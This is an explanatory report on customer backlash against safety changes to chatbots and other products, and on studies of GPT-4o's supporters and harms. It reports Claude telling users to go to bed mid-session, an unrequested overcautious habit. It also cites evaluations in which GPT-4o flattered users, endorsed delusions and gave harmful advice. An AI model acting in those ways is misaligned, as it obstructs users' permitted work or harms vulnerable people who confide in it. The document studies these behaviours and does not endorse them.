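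According to Codependent AI, the reminders became common again in 2026, after GPT-4o's retirement led many people who use chatbots as companions to switch to Claude. The site is partisan, and its account is based on users' own experience.

By May 2026 people were also complaining that Claude told them to go to bed, sometimes in the morning or soon after they had started work. Noqta (2026) attributed this to the reminder and to instructions about users' wellbeing in Claude's system prompt, but Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported that even Anthropic did not seem to fully understand the cause. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the habit "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models, which counts as at most a promise on the scale of concessions.

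Anthropic went further in a dispute unrelated to safety. On 4 March 2026 it reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, to make replies faster. After users reported worse results, Anthropic said the change was wrong, and by 20 April it had fixed this and two other faults. A default setting is easy to change back, while a habit with an uncertain cause may take another round of training to remove, so the contrast does not prove that the company takes complaints about safety measures less seriously.

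### What users got back

The table grades each outcome on the scale of concessions, leaving out anything the company had planned from the start.

| Case | Largest concession | Time to first concession | Did the behaviour return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, erotic role-play | Option for some users | About seven weeks | Yes, for people who had joined before 1 February 2023 |
| Bing Chat, long conversations | Partial reversal | A few days | In part, with 20 turns instead of five after six weeks |
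| Character.AI, open-ended chat for under-18s | None | None made | No. Teenagers got Stories instead |
| Claude, reminders and sleep advice | A promise at most | Unclear, as complaints built up over months | Not by May 2026, when an employee hoped for a fix in later models |

Only Luka gave some users back exactly what it had taken away, and it did so for a closed group. Nobody could join after 1 February, so the group could only shrink as people left the app. OpenAI also limited its restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 to some users, but anyone could join them by paying for a subscription. Luka's approach did more to keep the restored behaviour from reaching new users, but it did nothing to reduce the risk to existing users, some of whom were deeply attached to their companions.

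Microsoft had an easier problem because most testers asked for longer conversations, not for the behavior that had caused alarm. It could raise the limit a few turns at a time while watching for more outbursts. Luka and Character.AI had little room for such a compromise because their users wanted the conversations the companies had judged unsafe. Character.AI's Stories feature let teenagers keep using the characters, but no longer in open-ended conversation.

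## How have other products fared when safety changes angered customers?

Carmakers, phone makers and drug companies have also angered customers by changing products for safety. Some of these changes are decades old, so we can see which ones lasted. Economists have also estimated what users of the painkiller OxyContin did after its maker changed it.

### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, only 12 to 15% of Americans wore seat belts, according to the National Academies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags, but airbags were not ready. As a stopgap, it required almost all new cars from August 1973 to have an ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. They had to sit down before pulling out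 or latching the belt, because drivers had defeated an earlier warning buzzer by keeping the belt buckled behind them.

NHTSA did very little testing beforehand. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one relevant study that the agency had funded, which used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with the interlock, about 50% in cars with only a buzzer and light, and 23% in cars with neither. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) recounts that General Motors, Chrysler and two other carmakers asked NHTSA to drop the interlock, arguing that unreliable devices would annoy customers. NHTSA replied that this was speculation.

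The interlock got more people to wear belts. In a survey at 138 sites, 59% of drivers of 1974 cars were wearing at least a lap belt, compared with 28% of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer and light. But it also inconvenienced people who had done nothing wrong. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, and the button for overriding a faulty interlock sometimes failed, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. Many owners disconnected the device, often with a mechanic's help, and the gain in belt use shrank over time.

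By 19 October 1973 NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98% of them opposed it. Letter writers called it cumbersome and an infringement of their rights. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 for an amendment forbidding the requirement, after a debate full of stories about stranded motorists. Even the amendment's strongest opponent, John Moss, made little effort to save the interlock and concentrated on protecting NHTSA's power to require airbags. President Ford signed the final law in late October, 14 months after the rule took effect.

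Congress let NHTSA require a warning sound of at most eight seconds. In a later test with rental cars, 13.1% of drivers who got the new chime and light wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers who got no reminder. The revolt had therefore removed nearly all the safety benefit. Albaum writes that the public's reaction also cast a shadow over airbag rules for ten years. The U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still forbids NHTSA from requiring an interlock.

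Belt use rose anyway, from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% by the early 2000s, largely because states passed laws requiring belts and police enforced them visibly. Front-seat use reached 91.6% in 2022, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025). By then, carmakers had voluntarily installed front-seat warnings lasting 90 seconds or more in the vast majority of new cars. People who buckle up out of habit rarely hear these warnings, so a device that would have angered most drivers in 1974 now bothers few. Carmakers still resist some deadlines, though. In April 2026, NHTSA delayed a requirement for stronger warnings until September 2028 in response to their petitions.

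### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos stored in iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. The user's own device would turn each photo into a short code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of images that child-safety organisations had already identified. If an account had enough matches, Apple would have a person review them and would then report the account to a national clearing house. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022).

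Critics mainly worried that, if the system worked, governments might make Apple use it to search for other material, such as political images. They also feared that someone could plant illegal images in another person's account to get it flagged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the plan a "backdoor to your private life", and an open letter against it gathered more than 7,500 signatures, according to The Markup's *Decrypting Apple’s Plan to Scan Photos on Your Phone* (2021). Some Apple employees also objected.

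Apple first offered to have an independent auditor oversee the system, but the protests continued. On 3 September, about a month after the announcement, it postponed the plan in order to "collect input and make improvements" (Fortune, 2021). In December 2022 it dropped the plan and, on the same day, made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud Photos. This encryption prevents Apple from viewing the pictures, which makes it harder to introduce scanning on its servers later.

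By August 2023 Apple was making the same argument as its critics. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". It had concluded it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. The critics' objection was serious and came largely from people with relevant expertise, though a company also has good reason to present a retreat as a matter of principle. Unlike most complaints about the interlock, the objection concerned harm to third parties as well as annoyance to the customer.

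The children in the images had no comparable voice in 2021, although child-safety groups spoke for them. In February 2026 West Virginia sued Apple over its failure to detect child sexual abuse material. Apple made 267 reports to the clearing house in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials*. These numbers depend heavily on how hard each company looks and what services it runs, so they don't measure how much illegal material each holds. A federal court has sent the case back to state court, and Apple is appealing.

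Apple kept a milder feature from the original announcement, Communication Safety, which blurs nude pictures in children's messages and offers the children help. The analysis happens on the device, and Apple does not see the result. Apple had planned to notify parents if a young child viewed such a picture anyway, but dropped the plan after advocacy groups warned that it could endanger children with abusive parents, MacRumors reports. Apple launched the feature in December 2021 and strengthened it gradually. By 2023 it was on by default for child accounts and covered video. From iOS 18, a child under 13 has needed a parent's passcode to view a flagged picture. In June 2026 Apple announced that the feature would also block gore and violence.

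### Tumblr's ban on adult content

Tumblr, a blogging site that Verizon then owned, had long hosted a lot of sexual material. In November 2018, Apple removed Tumblr's app from the App Store because some users had posted images of child sexual abuse. Two weeks later, on 3 December, Tumblr announced that it would ban nearly all adult content starting on 17 December (Stampler, 2018). Its chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, told users that plenty of other sites carried adult content.

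The new rule covered far more than the illegal images that had caused the crisis. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) called it confusing and broad, and argued that it would censor the communities that had made Tumblr worthwhile. The filmmaker Courtney Trouble said queer and trans users would lose "a vital social component" of their community, according to PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019).

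Tumblr kept the ban, and its monthly page views fell 29%, from about 521 million in December to 370 million in February, according to estimates by the analytics firm SimilarWeb. In August 2019 Verizon sold the site to Automattic, the owner of WordPress, for a reported $3 million. Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it six years earlier, according to Total Telecom.

The ban did not cause all of that loss. Fortune (2019) noted when the site was sold that Yahoo had already cut $230 million from its valuation of Tumblr by early 2016. A May commentary in Fortune (2019), though scathing about the ban, said that young users had been leaving for years. The fall in traffic just after December is better evidence of the ban's effect than the sale price, although no one knows how Tumblr would have done without the ban.

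In 2022 Matt Mullenweg, chief executive of Tumblr's new owner, Automattic, said he personally agreed with the site's old permissive policy. But app stores restricted sexual content and financial companies refused to process payments for adult sites, so "no modern internet service in 2022" could have Tumblr's 2007 rules, he said in The Independent's *Tumblr boss says the internet has fundamentally changed its stance on pornography*. That autumn, almost four years after the ban, Tumblr allowed nudity again if users labelled it but continued to ban images of explicit sex acts, Dazed reported.

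### Users who switched to something more dangerous

A safety change can last and still do harm if it drives people to something worse. The best-studied case is OxyContin, an opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. The pill released its dose slowly, so people who misused it crushed it to get the full dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue replaced it in the United States with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. The old pill never returned, and in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve generic copies of it.

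Some people who had misused the old pill switched to heroin. Estimating how many is difficult because the new pill replaced the old one across the country at once, leaving no unaffected region for comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. After the change, heroin deaths rose much faster in states where misuse had been more common, as expected if the new pill pushed people toward heroin. The paper estimated that the new pill could explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010.

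*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths rose more where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. The paper estimated that for each opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one more heroin death, so the combined death rate did not fall.

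Both studies could overstate the new pill's effect, because states such as Florida were closing clinics that sold opioids freely at about the same time. The sharp break within a month makes the new pill a better explanation for the start of the rise than for everything that followed. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) found that states with more misuse before 2010 had larger increases in overdose deaths over the next decade, including deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the safer pill had reduced deaths in the long run by preventing new addictions.

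A safety change can increase total harm if it drives enough users to a more harmful product. Suppose the old product does an amount of harm *h* to each user, the new version does none, and a share *s* of users switches to a substitute that does harm *k* to each. The change reduces total harm only if *s* × *k* is less than *h*. If the substitute is five times as harmful as the old product, the change increases total harm once more than one in five users switch.

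Studies of online communities are more encouraging. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two Reddit forums, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose members set up their own websites after Reddit restricted the forums. The new sites had far fewer posts, active users and newcomers. The users whom the researchers could trace had already been unusually active on Reddit, and they posted less after moving. The higher number of posts per person on the new sites may therefore reflect who moved, rather than the restrictions making people more active.

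Some people may even move to something better. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that the number of newcomers to a recovery forum rose by 174% after Reddit banned r/Braincels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. It rose by 32% after a ban on r/MGTOW, a forum for men who avoid relationships with women. By contrast, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that posts labelled "AI-generated" increased sharply on one pornography site after legal and platform action against deepfakes, while the number labelled "Fakes" did not change significantly.

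The difference probably depends largely on how badly people need the product and how easily they can find another. Someone who is physically dependent on opioids can't just lose interest, while a casual forum member may not bother to follow the group to a new website.

### A reversal with no safety reason

Customers can also get angry at changes unrelated to safety. In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced the recipe of its main drink with a sweeter one, which people had preferred in about 200,000 taste tests. Drinkers complained so loudly that the company brought back the old recipe, as Coca-Cola Classic, within three months. The tests had not measured how people would feel about losing the drink they knew. Some of the anger at a safety change may also come from losing something familiar, and a company would face that anger whatever its reasons for the change.

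| Case | Reason for the change | Who bore the cost | Available alternatives | Time to first concession | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Fewer deaths and injuries in crashes | Drivers of new cars, including those who already wore belts | Disconnecting it | 14 months | A brief warning with no measurable effect |
| Apple's photo scanning | Finding images of child abuse | Potentially everyone who stored photos in iCloud | Storing photos elsewhere | One month for the delay, 16 months for the cancellation | Communication Safety, which Apple later strengthened |
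| Tumblr's adult-content ban | Illegal images and removal from the App Store | Adult users, artists and queer communities | Many other sites | Almost four years | A ban on explicit sex acts |
| OxyContin | Less misuse | People who were misusing the old pill | Other opioids, including heroin | None | The new pill |
| New Coke | Taste and sales | People who liked the old recipe | Other soft drinks | Under three months | The old recipe, with the new one alongside it for some years |

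### Why famous revolts can mislead

People remember a revolt largely because it succeeded, so such a table can't establish that companies usually give way. Suppose companies make 100 unpopular safety changes and reverse 20 of them. If journalists and historians write about 90% of the reversals but only 10% of the rest, the record will contain 18 reversals and 8 changes that held. A reader would think that protesters win about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

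There is also a bias in the other direction, because companies abandon some changes before anyone can protest. US law never stopped carmakers from installing interlocks voluntarily, but the National Academies found in the early 2000s that none was developing one and that memories of 1974 still made the industry cautious. The drivers who complained in 1974 influenced later cars without complaining again, but nobody would count this as a concession.

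Counting every change of a given kind gives a fairer picture than looking only at the famous ones. OpenAI retired at least seven models from ChatGPT between February and June 2026 and, unlike GPT-4o in August 2025, none of them came back. Most of those retirements were not mainly about safety, so they can't show how often safety changes succeed either. The famous cases are more useful for understanding how a revolt works than for predicting how often one will succeed.

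### What carries over to hosted models

Chatbot safety measures can produce false alarms much like the interlock's. A driver with groceries on the front seat was no safer because the car wouldn't start, and a user who mentions death while writing a novel is no safer after a sudden switch to a more cautious model. Such mistakes give a reason to join the protest to people who would never have objected to the measure's purpose. The interlock also shows the danger of testing a measure on people who have little at stake. Few people would take apart a rental car's wiring, and few people in a short trial of a new chatbot have months of conversations to lose.

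An angry driver could unplug the interlock and forget about it. Users of a hosted model may get around some restrictions by rewording a request, but they can't undo the change, so their anger is less likely to wear off. A lab can also reverse an unpopular change much more easily than the carmakers, who had to wait for Congress.

The number of people affected matters too. The interlock irritated a large share of new-car buyers every time they drove, and those buyers had representatives in Congress. A change in how a chatbot handles romance or grief may affect only a small minority deeply. Such a group can send a company many complaints, but it is unlikely to win a vote in Congress by 339 to 49. A clumsy filter that interrupts ordinary work would be much more like the interlock.

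Tumblr's experience suggests that a change is more likely to last when an outside party would punish the company for reversing it. Chatbot companies also depend on app stores and payment processors, and some now face laws on AI companions. Apple had less outside pressure to go ahead with scanning, and because the feature hadn't launched, dropping it took nothing away from customers. A lab that announces a restriction long before introducing it can likewise learn of a serious flaw before launch, but it can also easily drop a sound plan.

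The OxyContin studies give labs reason to worry, especially about attached users, who may look for copies of a lost model or move to an app with fewer safeguards. But the studies' estimates should not be applied directly to chatbots, because heroin was far more dangerous than the pill it replaced, while a rival chatbot might be more dangerous than the old model, about as safe, or safer. To know whether a restriction had reduced harm overall, a lab would have to find out what happened to the people who left, which its own usage figures don't show.

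## Who protests, and why?

Some of the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o considered it a companion, while others had built their work around it. In February 2026, Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* described Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who had considered herself married to Lucian, a ChatGPT companion, since the previous Valentine's Day. Another user complained on X that losing the model without notice was "a huge blow to business".

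### What GPT-4o's supporters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined a sample of 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o. The posts dated from 6 to 14 August 2025, around GPT-4o's first removal. Two researchers read every post. About 27% showed relational attachment, meaning the writer treated GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% showed practical dependence. Just over 6% showed both.

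The 13% figure probably overstates how many people were protesting about their work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) received the code for productivity and automation. Another 143 received the code for feeling respected, validated and understood, which the study's codebook also lists under practical dependence. Attachment also appeared in only a minority of posts, since 59% fitted none of the ten codes.

Wu's study covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts. Of these, 57,419 were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count toward two reasons, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

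| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Many posts also asked for more than the model's return. Among those that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, slightly more than the 42% that asked for access to GPT-4o. Only about 1% requested compensation or a similar remedy. About 13% objected to people calling GPT-4o's users addicted or deluded. In October 2026, 量子位 quoted a supporter who still insisted that the campaign was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

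Wu found that 2.3% of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives, such as another chatbot or the API. More users may have looked for one, since people who found a good substitute had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. A case file by the #Keep4o Community (2026) cites a survey of 645 people in which 90% of users with health conditions or disabilities had tried to find an alternative. Of those who tried, 95% said no other model could replace GPT-4o. Among users with disabilities, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential accessibility aid. The campaign uses these figures to argue its case, and a survey of GPT-4o's community probably missed many people who had switched without much regret. Still, respondents described a practical need that "attachment" does not capture well.

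Wu's percentages are less precise than they look. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, classified the posts. So far, Wu has checked only the classification of reasons, on 200 posts, using five AI models and one human. Agreement on the six main reasons ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The campaign's case file reports another analysis of what appears to be the same set of posts. A trusted relationship was again the most common reason, at 36%, but 18% cited the lack of a substitute, compared with 28% in Wu's analysis. The importance of relationships therefore seems fairly certain, while the other shares depend more on how the researcher defines the categories.

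### Anger at losing a choice

Psychologists use the term "reactance" for people's resistance when someone takes away a freedom they thought they had. Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory in 1966, argued that people then want the freedom back and may find the forbidden option more attractive. A user who seldom used a model might therefore demand it back because OpenAI had removed it without asking.

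Lai searched the posts for two signs of reactance. The first was language about a loss of choice, scored from 0 for none to 3 for strongly coercive terms such as "forced" or "imposed". The second was language about rights, consent or a say in decisions. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the rest. Language about friendship, grief or betrayal was also somewhat more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

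This fits reactance, but the evidence is limited. Rights language appeared in 16 of the 31 posts with strongly coercive wording (51.6%). It appeared in 14.6% of the 41 posts that described a loss of choice explicitly but less forcefully, no higher than in posts that mentioned the loss only vaguely or not at all. If anger rose steadily with the sense of lost freedom, this middle group should have used more rights language. Lai says rights language may increase only once people feel coerced, but treats the result as suggestive.

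The analysis has two further problems. It counted each post separately, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so one person who often wrote about being "forced" could have influenced the result several times. The two measures are also close in meaning. Lai used separate word lists for them, but complaining about being forced to switch is already close to making a claim about consent.

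Wu offers some independent support. Of the posts that cited users' rights or fair treatment, 34% gave no other reason, the highest share among the main categories, compared with 11% of posts that praised the model's style. Some people evidently objected to how OpenAI had made the decision without also arguing that GPT-4o was better. But the argument they made in public may not reflect what upset them most. They may have chosen rights language because it seemed more likely to persuade a company than an account of grief.

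### Missing what they already had

Loss aversion could produce much the same protest even if users don't resent OpenAI's control. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, often about twice as strongly. If a new model improves a user's spreadsheet work by three units and makes casual conversation worse by two, the user is one unit better off overall. But if losses count double, the change feels like three minus four, or one unit worse.

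If loss aversion drives these protests, users will object to losing whichever model they are used to, even if newcomers would prefer its replacement. The complaints in November 2026 about losing GPT-5.6 fit this prediction, since GPT-5.6 was itself a successor to models that GPT-4o's supporters had rejected. The anger over New Coke, which followed successful taste tests, fits it too. But both reactions also fit a simpler explanation, that the new version was worse for the people complaining.

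None of these studies of chatbot users measured loss aversion. In Wu's table, 28% of posts said GPT-4o had no equivalent alternative, which may reflect a sound comparison, an exaggerated sense of loss or both. To separate the two, a lab could randomly assign new users to one of two models and swap the models after a few months. If loss aversion were strong, each group would tend to miss the model it had started with.

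### Grief for a changed companion

Some users described something closer to bereavement. Psychologists call the perception that someone is no longer the same individual "identity discontinuity". Users can perceive this in a chatbot even if its name, the app and the old conversations remain. One person in Lai's sample had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues surveyed Replika users after the app removed erotic role-play in 2023. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed more also reported more mourning and worse mental health, according to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. This is a correlation, so distress could have made the companion seem more changed.

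Another survey by the same researchers, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), helps distinguish grief from ordinary disappointment. They asked Replika users to imagine losing their AI companion, a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, or a beloved pet. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion, but they expected to mourn it more than any of the other products, though less than a pet. Loss aversion would also apply to a favourite car, so it can't easily explain the difference. However, people often predict their own feelings poorly, and these were users of an app designed for companionship.

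In a September 2026 study, the group compared Replika with ChatGPT by classifying 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's 2023 change and the launch of GPT-5. Negative posts on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%, a smaller increase than the one described earlier for Replika. Expressions of loss rose on both forums. According to Boles, among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

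Minors can feel this kind of grief too, even when a company has good reason for the change. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s "a much-needed intervention", but notes that several users described it as "absolute hell". Changes short of removing a model can also prompt grief. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that about 17% of discussions in a Reddit community for people with AI partners concerned coping with model updates and loss. Some members said that their companion's personality drifted even when the model version had stayed the same.

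Grief does not always lead to protest. Users of the companion app Soulmate realised it was in trouble a few days before it shut down in 2023, Scientific American reports. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days around the shutdown. According to the university, most experienced the shutdown as a metaphorical or literal death, though a few were merely disappointed. Most coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another service, often with the companion's help before the app closed.

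Whether people try to move a companion to another model seems to depend on what they think the companion is. Someone who sees it as a set of memories and character traits can try to move it, while someone who sees it as inseparable from one model cannot. Lai argues that GPT-4o's supporters mostly took the second view, and so pressed OpenAI to restore the model. A reversal was also plainly possible, because OpenAI was still in business and still had the weights. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises research on several companion apps, which likewise found that users' reactions depended on who or what they thought had caused the change, whether it seemed final and how much power they felt they had.

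### Japanese and English reactions

The mix of grief and anger may also vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examines 74 Japanese and 76 English posts about the switch to GPT-5, collected from X, Reddit, YouTube and the blogging site note on 8 and 9 August 2025. Emotional attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Insults or attacks made up 9% of the English posts and 1% of the Japanese, and the English posts also contained more jokes and memes.

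The gap is too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but it may not reflect a difference between cultures. The study did not adjust for where each post appeared, and people write differently in a blog post than in a YouTube comment. It also did not measure how common attachment was among Japanese and English-speaking users in general, because it searched for posts about GPT-4o's removal.

Naito's subtitle refers to the effect of attachment on "regulatory acceptance", but the study did not measure attitudes to regulation. Its six categories covered attachment, criticism of the platform, habits, insults, performance and everything else. Naito infers from the speed and emotion of the reaction that users may resist even safety-motivated changes once many of them are attached, leaving less time to correct a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but a person who is furious with OpenAI for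 removing a model might still support a law that protects children from it. They might even want regulation that required companies to keep old models available. Testing the inference would require a survey that asks attached and unattached users about the same specific rules.

### A few thousand posters and hundreds of millions of users

The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study equal fewer than one per 100,000 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. A sample this small could still be representative if it were random, since 1,500 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate most opinions in a large population to within about three percentage points. But these people chose to post, and the two largest studies of the GPT-4o protest counted only those who used the campaign's own hashtag.

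Such selection can make a small group look like a majority. Suppose 2% of users were attached to a model, and one in 100 of them posted about losing it, compared with one in 10,000 other users. Attached users would then make up about two-thirds of the people posting. We therefore can't infer from the 27% in Lai's study or the 37% in Wu's how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o, or even how many disliked its removal.

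The Reddit study is somewhat better in this respect because it covered general forums, where satisfied users post too. Even in the month after GPT-5's launch, about two-thirds of the posts on the ChatGPT forum were positive or neutral. But De Freitas told Boles he expected Reddit users to react more extremely than the average person, though he thought the average person would be affected too.

Posts can also understate distress. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that society does not generally recognise grief for an AI, so people who expect ridicule may play down or hide their feelings. Many people could be affected. Boles cites polling in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Most of them probably have no special bond with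 one model, but those who do may never mention it on X.

### Cause and effect

Even a perfectly representative set of posts would not make clear what had upset people. When GPT-5 arrived, users lost GPT-4o and several other models at once, and the system that chose between GPT-5's models was faulty for part of the rollout. The rise in negative posts on Reddit reflects all of these problems. It may also reflect a change in who was posting, if angry users joined the forum that month and contented ones stayed away.

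The comparison between Replika and ChatGPT has a similar weakness. The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum, perhaps because the app encourages intimacy. But it could also have been stronger because Replika removed a specific sexual feature, while OpenAI replaced a general-purpose model, or because the two services attract different people.

The mental health findings are even harder to interpret. On both forums, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to write about poor mental health after the change. Losing the companion may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have been more likely to form such a bond. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* distinguishes the dependence that can develop while an app is working normally from the distress that follows an interruption. De Freitas suspects that users'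 circumstances and the apps' design both play a part. His team also relied on word counts rather than assessments of patients.

OpenAI could have learned much more than outside researchers. Because it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT accounts at almost the same time, it had no comparable group of ChatGPT users who still had the model. If it had first removed the model from a random tenth of accounts, it could have compared those users with the rest on usage, cancellations and answers to a short wellbeing survey, which would also have reached people who never post online.

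## Was GPT-4o harmful, and can a model stay warm without the harm?

Many users grieved for GPT-4o, but people can grieve for something that was bad for them. In the October 2025 livestream, Altman said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished. The model's supporters credit it with saving lives. Both claims could be true, because a chatbot can help most of the people who confide in it and still seriously harm a few.

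### OpenAI's own figures

The day before the livestream, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment in a given week. It also compares how often the GPT-5 retrained in early October gave "undesired" responses with the rates for GPT-4o and the mid-August GPT-5. Responses counted as undesired if they fell short of guidelines OpenAI had reviewed with outside clinicians.

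| Possible sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Drop in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o (hard test conversations) | Drop compared with August's GPT-5 (real use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 42% | About 80% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. But these people may be in distress for any reason, and many would have been in distress without ChatGPT. GPT-5 was also the default model by then, so we can infer little about GPT-4o from these shares.

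Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose 5 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis, and a detector flags 90% of them but also 5 in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 9.5 in 10,000 users overall, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

The comparison with GPT-4o is more useful. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. However, OpenAI chose the conversations and wrote the standard, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI reported only the relative drop, so a 39% improvement could mean a fall from 10% to 6% or from 80% to 49%. The comparison also used October's GPT-5, not the version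 that first replaced GPT-4o.

### Tests by outside researchers

Researchers outside OpenAI also found GPT-5 safer. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o for Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition rather than only recommending a crisis line. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT lab found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports both results but gives no error rates.

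GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o but still not safe. In November 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* rated ChatGPT and three rivals an "Unacceptable" risk to teenagers, even though all four had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm.

Most researchers test models through the API, but Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, also tested them in ChatGPT. They had another AI model play a user drifting into mania or conspiracy theories. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns and graded every reply. After weighting for severity, they found three times as much flattery, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered the user about once per turn. GPT-4o did almost twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, so API tests can misrepresent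 what users experienced.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested various models on real chats from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm, mostly after talking to GPT-4o. Each of the 589 extracts stopped at one of the user's messages, and the model was asked for the next reply. GPT-4o endorsed a delusion in 36.7% of the relevant replies, while the later GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2%. GPT-4o also did worse than both older and newer models on a broader measure of delusional behaviour, with a rate of about 50%, against 32% for GPT-4 Turbo and 16% for GPT-5.4.

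The researchers picked the extracts because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, and GPT-4o had written most of those replies. This could make the model look worse than it usually was. But GPT-4o did much better in the replay than in the original chats, so something in the live service, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, may have made it more dangerous. Longer conversations were also riskier. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%.

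### Collections of cases

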